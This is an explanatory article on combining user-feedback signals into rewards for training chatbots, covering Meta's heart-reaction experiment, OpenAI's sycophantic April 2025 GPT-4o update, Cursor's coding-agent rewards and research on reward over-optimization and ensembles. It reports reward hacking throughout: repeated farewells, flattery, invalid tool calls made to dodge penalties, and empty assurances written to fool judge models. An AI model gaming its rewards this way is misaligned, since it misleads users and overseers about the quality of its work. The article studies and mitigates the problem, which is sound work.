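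Given one hearted and one unhearted message from later conversations, the heart model scored the hearted one higher about 85 percent of the time. Meta also had the model score answers from ten earlier versions of the chatbot to 10,000 fixed prompts, then compared each version's average score with the change in hearts when it went live. The correlation was 0.95, so Meta could estimate before a release whether an update would get more hearts. But Meta hadn't trained those ten versions to raise the heart model's score, and a version trained to do that might learn to give responses that score well without earning hearts.

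Another possible problem was that the heart data didn't pair two answers to the same prompt, as expert comparisons do. To see how much this mattered, the team took Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons, kept one answer from each pair, and labeled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3 percent less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on full comparisons.

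### Three weights and a live test

All three versions started from Llama 3 70B, and their rewards put a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which is 0, 9 or 23 percent of the total. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live heart rate, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
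| Average heart model score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,097 and 1,280. The 95 percent confidence interval is under 1 percent to 19 percent for the smaller gain and 19 to 37 percent for the larger. These intervals assume that every prompt is independent, but one person can send many prompts, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

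Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 percent at the lower heart weight and 16 percent at the higher one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would turn the 16 percent drop into a 2 percent drop. The gaps between scores are more informative. At the lower weight, the gap of 0.07 means the helpfulness model predicts that people would prefer the answer from the version without hearts about 52 percent of the time. At the higher weight, the gap of 0.25 means about 56 percent. These are modest losses for a typical answer, though losses on some prompts could be larger than the average.

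The loss is a little surprising because the team generally found hearts and helpfulness to be positively correlated. The team's explanation is that training has a limited budget, so effort spent on hearts leaves less for everything else. Raising the heart weight to 0.3 also cut helpfulness's share of the total weight from 70 to 54 percent, although the helpfulness coefficient stayed the same.

Safety violations rose by 1.4 points at the lower heart weight and 1.3 at the higher one. Each weight had only one training run, so some of the increase could be chance.

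Most visibly, responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Their average length barely changed. The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat.

### Why the model kept saying goodbye

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, because people often leave hearts as they say goodbye. The heart model learned this pattern, and the policy learned to write farewells. When a user greeted a version trained on hearts, it replied, "Hello! It was nice chatting with you." When another user typed gibberish, the version with the highest heart weight said goodbye several times in a row. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

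*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) offers a useful way to describe the problem. A recorded reaction requires a user who likes the response and also takes the trouble to react:

$$P(\text{heart}) = P(\text{likes it}) \times P(\text{reacts} \mid \text{likes it})$$

Suppose 90 percent of users like a useful answer in the middle of a conversation, and one in a thousand of those users leaves a heart. The chance of a heart is then 0.09 percent. If only 60 percent like a farewell, but two in a thousand of those users leave a heart, the chance is 0.12 percent. Even a model that predicts hearts perfectly would score the farewell higher, so more data wouldn't fix the mistake of treating the chance of a heart as a measure of how much people like the response.

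But the extra goodbyes probably explain little of the rise in hearts. At the higher weight, the share of responses containing "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points. If those responses were twice as likely as others to get a heart, they would raise the overall heart rate by only about 2 percent, far less than the 28 percent rise. Counting the word "bye" misses other farewells, but most of the increase in hearts probably came from the warmer tone.

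Han and colleagues saw no obvious reward hacking at a heart weight of 0.1, because that version didn't repeat its farewells, but its use of "bye" had nearly tripled. The team's remedy was to try several weights and avoid the ones that caused visible problems. It also suggested, as future work, rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, much as NVIDIA's team rewarded short answers only when they were correct. A helpfulness model should give a high score to a goodbye when the user is leaving, but not when the user has just said hello.

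### Refusals and factual errors

Users rarely leave hearts on refusals, so the heart model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. The team tried removing such examples from the training data with a small safety classifier, but this helped only marginally. The team left the examples in and relied on the safety reward to compensate. But each reward had its own prompts, so the safety reward could offset the heart model's bias only indirectly.

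The heart model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Some people leave hearts on factual answers, but they can only reward an answer for seeming correct. The team concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone and style. A heart model's score would therefore be a poor measure of whether the chatbot's warning to the user who plans to stop taking their medication was accurate.

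### OpenAI's April 2025 update

OpenAI finished releasing its GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25, 2025, and users quickly complained that ChatGPT had become absurdly flattering. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that when one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe," the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential." OpenAI acknowledged more serious problems, including that the model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

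OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, improvements to memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

The medication example shows how this can happen. Without a thumbs reward, the candid answer leads the agreeable one by 0.29. Suppose a thumbs reward with a weight of 0.4 cuts that lead by 0.20, and a second change to training cuts it by 0.15. The candid answer still wins after either change alone, so a developer who tested them separately would find no problem. With both changes, the agreeable answer wins by 0.06.

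OpenAI tested the combined update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and hadn't asked the experts to look for it. The company released the update largely because of the positive results from users.

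Current and former employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the winning version, called HH inside the company, beat several other candidates in the live tests, and that users were more likely to return to it daily. They also said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users too much.

The live test was a poor check on the thumbs reward, because OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the results it examines in such tests. A model trained to earn approval should do well on a test that counts approval, even if its advice has got worse. Return visits were a separate measure, but they also favored HH. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people expected to return more often to a chatbot that took their side in a conflict.

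### What OpenAI didn't disclose

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and gave no figures to support it. It didn't publish the weights on its reward signals, identify the main signal, or explain how it converted thumbs ratings into a reward. It also didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much of the flattery that reward caused.

It isn't clear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, describes the ratings as a regular part of teaching the company's models and says the update focused too much on short-term feedback. But the longer account calls the thumbs reward "additional." Perhaps OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, or in a reward with less influence.

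The employees' accounts support OpenAI's explanation, since teams that examined HH concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, included the restored late-March version among those he described as too sycophantic. The April changes therefore probably worsened an existing problem, and removing the thumbs reward might not have been enough to fix it.

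### How the two cases compare

Meta's experiment shows the effect of a new signal more clearly than OpenAI's case does, because Meta's three versions differed only in the heart weight. Hearts changed the chatbot's behavior even at 9 percent of the total weight. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the effect of the thumbs reward can't be isolated. OpenAI's case is more informative about testing, because it shows how a company can check each part and still approve a harmful combination.

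The two chatbots also had different problems. Meta's said goodbye too often, while HH tried to keep people talking. The use of hearts or thumbs may not explain this difference, because OpenAI didn't describe when people press its thumbs buttons, and other parts of the update may have made HH so eager to continue. Han and colleagues also didn't report whether their more cheerful chatbot was more likely to agree with users who were wrong, so it may have shared some of HH's sycophancy.

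Neither company reported whether users were better off, for example whether they made better decisions after asking for advice. Their evidence also doesn't establish a safe weight for user reactions, because Meta's nominal weight of 0.1 could have a very different effect in another developer's formula. Neither company compared its method with a threshold or a minimum, so we can't tell whether combining the signals differently would have avoided the problems.

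### Meta's later retreat from direct rewards

Another Meta team later decided against using user reactions as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained the main reward model on annotators' choices between responses. They also trained smaller models to predict five user signals: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, and written feedback.

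These models had several biases that a policy could exploit. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so the thumbs model had much the same flaw as the heart model. Users also tended to ignore a clarifying question and reward the final answer that followed it. The thumbs model therefore favored long answers over questions, even when a good answer required a question first.

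Other biases came from the conversation around the response. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions by recognizing the type of use, without judging the response. Such a model would give little help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. The models also relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

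The team had a warning from its twelfth version. A reward model trained on user conversations scored that version's responses higher than its predecessor's 70.7 percent of the time, compared with a typical 50 to 65 percent for successful versions. A reward model trained on internal conversations scored them higher only 43.7 percent of the time. In the live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9 percent. Nie and colleagues don't specify how much the user signals contributed to this version's reward, so we can't attribute the failure to thumbs or hearts alone.

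After this, the team used user signals only as extra scores when ranking candidate responses for the next round of training data. It kept two of the five signals, continuing the conversation and thumbs-up, because they performed most consistently. Nie and colleagues don't say how much weight they gave these scores.

Like the later system, Meta's heart experiment trained on selected responses, with Han and colleagues choosing the best of four. But the heart model supplied the reward for a whole set of prompts in that experiment, while in the later system user signals only supplemented the annotators' preferences, which were the main standard. The two user signals also tended to match the annotator-based model on which versions were better, so they probably didn't change its choices very often.

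A chatbot's farewell may earn a heart from the user, but it makes another message less likely, so hearts at the end of a chat and continued conversation have opposite biases as signals. Using both might discourage unnecessary goodbyes, though too much weight on continuation could produce a chatbot that tries to keep people from leaving.

Engagement was also the team's main measure of success. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased it, and the largest increase in how much active users engaged was 19.4 percent. These results show that the training method achieved Meta's goal, but people can talk to an AI character for longer without benefiting from it.

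### OpenAI's later statements

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction." Three months later, OpenAI reported in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it regards as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

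OpenAI didn't say how it would measure or weight long-term satisfaction. It also didn't say whether return visits affect training or only help managers judge the product. The difference matters because HH did well on return visits. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

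OpenAI later had a problem with a reward that didn't come from users. According to the company's *Where the goblins came from*, one of its reward signals favored words for creatures, and its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins too often. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The effects of a bad reward can therefore persist in the next model even after a developer identifies the problem.

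### Cursor's rewards for code

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can train its coding agent on fresh user responses and release a new version every five hours. In live tests, this training made the agent's edits 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the user's code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent.

The agent still exploited flaws in the reward. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. The agent learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as failures.

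Another part of the reward depended on the edits the agent made. The agent could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question, so it began asking too many questions and making fewer edits. Cursor noticed the decline and changed the reward. Meta's thumbs model had the opposite bias and scored clarifying questions too low. Whether a reward encourages too many questions or too few depends on how the developer scores a turn that doesn't yet contain an answer.

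Cursor doesn't publish the weights for its coding agent, but it gives an example of reward values for Tab, its tool for suggesting a programmer's next edit. In Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

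$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The policy therefore gets a higher average reward by showing suggestions only when they have more than a 25 percent chance of acceptance. With these values, one accepted suggestion offsets three rejected ones. If a developer considered an interruption as bad as an accepted suggestion is good, the two values would be equal in size and the threshold would be 50 percent.

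The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. If the 28 percent is a relative increase, programmers accepted about 1 percent more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) while seeing far fewer that they didn't want. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of each suggestion and the possibility of further suggestions elsewhere in the code, but the company hasn't published the formula.

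## Over-optimization and how far several models protect against it

Cursor could see its agent making fewer edits, but over-optimization is usually harder to notice because the reward keeps rising while quality gets worse. Measuring it requires reliable judgments of thousands of answers at every stage of training, and paying people to make them all would be very expensive.

### The gold-model experiment

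Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the gold model, whose judgments they treated as correct. They generated 100,000 pairs of answers, used the gold model to label the better answer in each pair, and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on most of these labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized against one of the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

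At first both scores rose. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy's score kept rising. The team tracked how far the policy had moved from its starting point using $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that simple formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's errors eat into the gain. In best-of-n selection the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, and quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the curve looks like this:

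| Answers to choose from ($n$) | KL divergence | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

In this example, choosing among four answers gives more than half of the best possible gain, and the gain declines slowly after its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted their results for $n$ up to 60,000.

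Larger proxies and more data led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, so a rare signal may not provide enough data to train a useful reward model. A larger policy didn't over-optimize sooner, since its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. A KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues suspected that this result depended on their training settings.

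Random noise in the proxy can't fully explain the decline. If the proxy's score is true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed, the real part of any measured gain is the fraction

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When quality and the proxy's error have equal variance, half of each gain in the proxy score is a real gain in quality, however far the optimization goes. Quality would then rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. A fall in quality suggests that the proxy's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the answers the proxy was trained on.

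Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, found direct evidence that a reward model is less accurate on answers unlike its training data. They divided a policy's answers by whether they contained any token that would have been very unlikely in that data. The reward model agreed with a gold model about 76 percent of the time on answers without such a token, but only 58 percent of the time on answers with one. Answers with such tokens also became more common as the policy's training continued.

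### Copy ensembles and their three rules

If a reward model goes wrong on unfamiliar answers, several copies of it may go wrong in different ways. That is the reasoning behind copy ensembles, in which every model predicts the same target. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores of $k$ copies into one reward:

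$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{penalty}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_i)$$

The last rule subtracts more when the copies disagree, and $\lambda$ controls how much. Suppose five copies score an ordinary answer and a strange one that exploits a flaw in the first copy.

| | Ordinary answer | Strange answer |
|---|---|---|
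| Scores from five copies | 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 2.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Worst case | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.60 | 0.49 |

The mean favors the strange answer, because a single large error can outweigh four sensible scores. Both cautious rules favor the ordinary one.

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five small reward models, which were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, they reversed a quarter of the gold model's preference labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

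In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious rules showed no over-optimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. All three rules beat the average single reward model, by about 30 percent with clean labels and up to about 75 percent with noisy ones.

Over-optimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality. The ensemble therefore let the policy move further from its starting point before quality suffered.

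In an ensemble of five reward models, all five must score every answer. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) reduced this computation by putting three heads on one shared network and taking the lowest score. This worked about as well as three separate reward models. All three heads predicted the same preference, so this was still a copy ensemble.

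### Why copies make the same mistakes

The results looked less encouraging when a team at Google used real human comparisons. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each into five reward models, again varying the seed. With 25 reward models for each task and model size, they could compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining.

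All 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but when two with separate pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Test accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of what a policy will learn from a reward model.

In a summarization test, summaries chosen by a single reward model of the largest size beat the starting policy's an average of 85.3 percent of the time, as judged by an even larger reward model. An ensemble of these models with shared pretraining reached 87.3 percent, and one with separate pretraining reached 90 percent. Taking the mean of an ensemble's scores usually worked as well as any other method, and taking the minimum was generally worse, contrary to what the earlier experiment with noisy labels would suggest.

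Taking the minimum also required a correction, because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. Each copy can add its own constant to every score for a given prompt, and the copy with the lowest constant would then always supply the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small term to the loss that kept the scores for each pair of responses centered near zero. A developer who takes the minimum of several signals faces a harder version of this problem, because the signals also differ in scale.

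In reinforcement learning, true quality still fell in many runs, though least often with separate pretraining. The team examined five habits that policies picked up even when training on an ensemble:

- Chatbots trained for helpfulness wrote about half of their answers as lists, compared with about 8 percent in the human comparison data.
- Summarizers trained on people's preferences doubled the length of their summaries.
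- They also copied much longer passages from the original text.
- Summarizers trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries.
- They also left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong.

Every model in the ensemble gave these habits high scores, so neither taking the minimum score nor penalizing disagreement could discourage them. Lists were equally common among the answers annotators had preferred and the ones they had rejected, so the models had all extrapolated in the same wrong direction rather than learned an obvious preference for lists from the data. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to disagree about borderline cases and to be too confident about examples unlike their training data, which are the kind a policy produces after long optimization.

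### Four different judges

Copies of one model may be too similar. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tried judges from different developers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, on grade-school math problems without using the correct answers. A judge model read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to "Yes."

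With Qwen acting as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent. With training far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise. The solutions were by then full of empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer."

The team then added three judges from other model families, Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral NeMo, and averaged the four logarithms. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again as the policy found ways of writing that most of the judges scored highly. This was a fairly demanding test, because averaging logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so a single very low probability lowers the reward sharply. If three judges give "Yes" 99 percent and the fourth gives it 1 percent, the reward is −1.16, compared with −0.11 when all four give it 90 percent.

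A little ground truth worked much better than extra judges. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the correct answer on 10 percent of problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1 percent it declined only slightly. Advice about medication or divorce has no answer key, so a developer would need a substitute, such as a small set of cases that experts had examined carefully. Nobody has shown that this would work as well as correct answers did for arithmetic.

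### How many judges a panel is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why a panel can fail in this way. Suppose each judge's error has a part $c$ that all $J$ judges share and a part $u_j$ of its own, independent of the rest. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u_j)}{J}$$

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. If both parts have a variance of 0.5, the total error variance is 1 with one judge, 0.625 with four, and still 0.505 with a hundred. Disagreement between the judges depends only on $u_j$, so a penalty for disagreement can't detect the shared part.

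The judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates flattery by 0.2, the scores are the same as they would be if flattery really made answers 0.2 better. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence from outside the panel.

If the judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ and equal variances, the panel is worth

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

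independent judges. In one of their tests, a panel of four was worth about 1.5. With equal variances, that implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The estimate may be somewhat pessimistic. It measured errors against another model's scores, and that model's own mistakes look like an error shared by the whole panel.

Harder optimization makes any remaining error more harmful. Under the paper's assumptions, the panel overrates the best of $K$ answers by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, where $v$ bounds the spread of the panel's error. This limit leaves out any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Going from 4 answers to 64 raises the limit by 73 percent.

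Afrin and Shihab also had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. The model writing the answers was very weak, and only 44 of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. Choosing by the judges' mean score found a correct answer on 12 problems, choosing by their minimum score found one on 13, and the best single judge found one on 9. None of the rules they tried was reliably better than the plain mean. The full panel beat the average single judge by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 0.3 to 5.8 points, so the benefit of the panel seems real but small.

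### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Another approach avoids relying on a panel to reveal its own mistakes. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the proxy has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward on the starting policy's behavior. They then train the policy to do as well as possible under the least favorable true reward that fits this assumption. With both rewards in standard deviations from the starting average, and provided the policy does nothing the starting policy would never do, the true improvement is at least

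$$r\,\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{proxy}}] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{proxy}}]^2}$$

where $\chi^2$, like the KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from its start. Suppose $r$ is 0.4 and training raises the proxy reward by 2. If $\chi^2$ is 4.1, true quality must have improved by at least 0.51. If the policy changed much more to get the same proxy gain and $\chi^2$ is 9, quality could be as much as 1.25 below where it started. The method therefore penalizes changes in behavior that don't pay for themselves in proxy reward.

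In a chatbot test with a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter model providing the true reward, an ensemble raised the true reward only slightly above the starting policy's and did worse than the robust method in the worst case. The worst-case comparison favored the robust method, which trains directly for that case, but the small gain in true reward counts against the ensemble regardless. Liu and colleagues note that a developer could use both methods, with the ensemble supplying a better proxy. The developer would still have to choose $r$, which nobody can measure without access to the true reward.

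### Whether per-signal models protect in the same way

Per-signal models can be combined with the same formulas as a copy ensemble, but the results mean different things. Taking the lowest score across copies gives a cautious estimate of one quantity, while taking it across signals gives a high reward only when every quantity is high.

In the medication example, the candid answer scored 0.4 for thumbs-up, 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety. If five copies of the thumbs-up model scored it between 0.3 and 0.5, that spread would show some uncertainty about how popular the answer is, and using the lowest score, 0.3, would be prudent. Taking the minimum over the three different signals gives 0.4, but this isn't prudent. Until the thumbs-up score reaches the helpfulness score of 0.7, the policy can earn more reward only by making the answer more popular, and thumbs-up is probably the easiest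 of the three signals to raise through flattery.

Penalizing disagreement makes even less sense across signals. The candid answer's three scores have a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.21. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, as Eisenstein and colleagues did with copies of a reward model, leaves 0.46. A bland answer that scores 0.6 on every signal would lose nothing to the penalty and win. But the signals disagree because the candid answer is both safe and unpopular, so the penalty has no error to correct.

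A developer could combine the two methods by training several reward models for each signal, making a cautious estimate of each signal from its own models, and then applying the weights. Three signals with five models each would require 15 reward models, or 15 heads on a shared network. This would account for uncertainty about each score, but the weights would still determine the tradeoffs between signals.

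Separate signals provide some of an ensemble's protection when they are all evidence of the same thing. Suppose two signals measure the quality of an answer on the same scale, with equally large errors. Averaging them removes only 5 percent of the error variance if the errors have a correlation of 0.9, but 40 percent if the correlation is 0.2. Meta's heart and thumbs models both scored farewells too highly, so adding the thumbs model to the heart model is probably not much better than adding a copy of the heart model. An expert's rating of the same answer is more likely to have different errors.

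### When another signal helps and when it hurts

Whether a second signal blocks a particular trick depends on how much the trick lowers that signal's score and on the weights. Suppose an unnecessary goodbye raises an answer's heart score by 0.3 and lowers its helpfulness score by 0.2. With a weight of 0.3 on hearts and 0.7 on helpfulness, the goodbye changes the reward by 0.09 − 0.14 = −0.05, so training discourages it. If the heart weight rises to 0.5 and the helpfulness weight stays at 0.7, the change is +0.01 and training encourages the goodbye.

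Combining rewards also partly protects image generators from over-optimization. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes training on GenEval, an automatic check for whether a picture contains the requested objects. Models trained on this check alone drew the objects but simplified the background or left it out. Adding a reward based on human preferences produced richer scenes, and the shortcuts appeared later and were less severe. They could still become dominant with long enough training, so the paper also recommends stopping early.

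Adding a signal can also make over-optimization worse by giving the policy an easier way to earn reward. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the combined reward rose while the accuracy of the answers fell, because the policy had maximized its rewards for format and length. This can happen even when neither reward contains an error, since format, like length in NVIDIA's experiments, is easier to learn than good reasoning. According to *COPO* (2025), when every answer in a GRPO group has the right format and the same wrong reasoning, the rewards are identical, so the policy learns nothing from that group.

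Changing the aggregation rule helps prevent this, for example by rewarding format only when the answer is correct, or by using the log-sigmoid rule, which has diminishing returns. Adding more copies of the format reward or making it more accurate would not prevent it.

Reaching the Pareto front does not guarantee good answers either. *Multi-Reward Hacking* points out that the usual theory of multiple objectives treats each objective as valuable in itself, whereas feedback signals are proxies for something unmeasured. A flattering answer that contains a falsehood may get the highest possible thumbs-up score. No other answer can then beat it on every signal, so it can be on the Pareto front and still mislead the user.

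### A stopping point for each signal

If each signal is useful only up to a point, a developer could try to find that point and hold training there. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues tested this idea with two rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the model's wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The team averaged several other automatic measures of vocabulary and variety as a stand-in for true quality.

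Training on either reward alone first improved this quality score and then lowered it. The team called the turning point that reward's proxy point. They then fitted a surface to the quality scores from all these runs, as a function of both rewards. The surface peaked at a different pair of reward values than the two separate proxy points.

An invented example shows how such a shift can arise. Suppose each point on either of two signals adds one point of quality but also one unit of padding, and the padding costs a quarter of its square. With scores $a$ and $b$, quality is

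$$Q = (a+b) - \frac{(a+b)^2}{4}$$

When training uses only one signal, quality peaks at a score of 2. When it uses both, quality peaks when the scores add up to 2, for example at 1 each. A developer who tested the signals separately and then aimed for 2 on both would get 4 − 4 = 0, no improvement. Signals that encourage the same side effect share a limit, so how far training can usefully raise one score depends on how far it has raised the others.

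To hold training at the chosen scores $\theta_i$, the most successful version kept the policy as close as possible to its starting point while requiring each reward to hit its target:

$$\min_\pi \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_i] = \theta_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

As in Safe RLHF, Lagrange multipliers act as weights that change during training. Here, though, a signal's weight can become negative when its average is too high, so the policy loses reward for scoring even higher. A rule that only sets a minimum can't do this, and in the version with minimums, the intent score drifted past its proxy point and the final quality was slightly lower.

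Both versions beat ordinary training with fixed weights, even though the team used the best fixed weights from ten trial runs, as many as it had used to find the proxy points. When training lasted three times as long, the version with exact targets was also more stable than the fixed weights. Targets 10 percent too high or too low gave worse results, and targets from the joint surface worked better than those from the separate tests.

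These results come from experiments with two automatic rewards and one small model, and no human ratings. The method also needs some access to the true measure of quality to find the targets. Moskovitz and colleagues showed that a search procedure could adjust the targets within a single training run, which saves computation but still requires checking quality from time to time. Their two targets worked only within a small range of values, so the search would probably be harder with five or ten signals.

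### Later tests of the constraint

In 2025, Dai and colleagues tested this kind of constraint on larger models, using a gold model based on Llama 3 8B to score the answers. The constraint kept the proxy reward near the chosen value, but the gold score kept changing. Evidently a policy can keep altering its answers while its proxy reward stays the same, so a fixed proxy score doesn't reliably mark the point where over-optimization begins. Training was also somewhat unstable, a common problem with multipliers that change during training.

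In the same experiments, policies trained on ensembles of four reward models over-optimized, whether the team took the lowest score or penalized disagreement among the models. The team's own method gave the best results. It assigns a very low value to any token that would have been implausible in the reward model's training data. This keeps the policy to the kinds of answers the reward model can score reliably, instead of limiting the policy's reward or its distance from the initial policy. The method can't correct a reward model that learned the wrong preference. For example, a heart model that scores farewells highly learned to do so from real farewells, so the method would treat them as plausible and not penalize them.

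The 2025 experiments used one preference target at a time, so they don't test the claim that stopping points shift when signals are correlated. Dai and colleagues leave rewards made of several signals to future work.

Other work has improved the mathematics of the constraint. Moskovitz and colleagues could guarantee only that the average of the policies over the whole training run would approach a solution, and only under idealized conditions. Developers release the last policy, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) offers a guarantee for that one, with a separate threshold for each objective. Those thresholds are minimums, so they don't stop the policy from pushing a signal too high. The proof also takes the thresholds as given, and finding good ones still requires fresh judgments of the policy's answers.

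## How to audit the tradeoffs a combined reward makes

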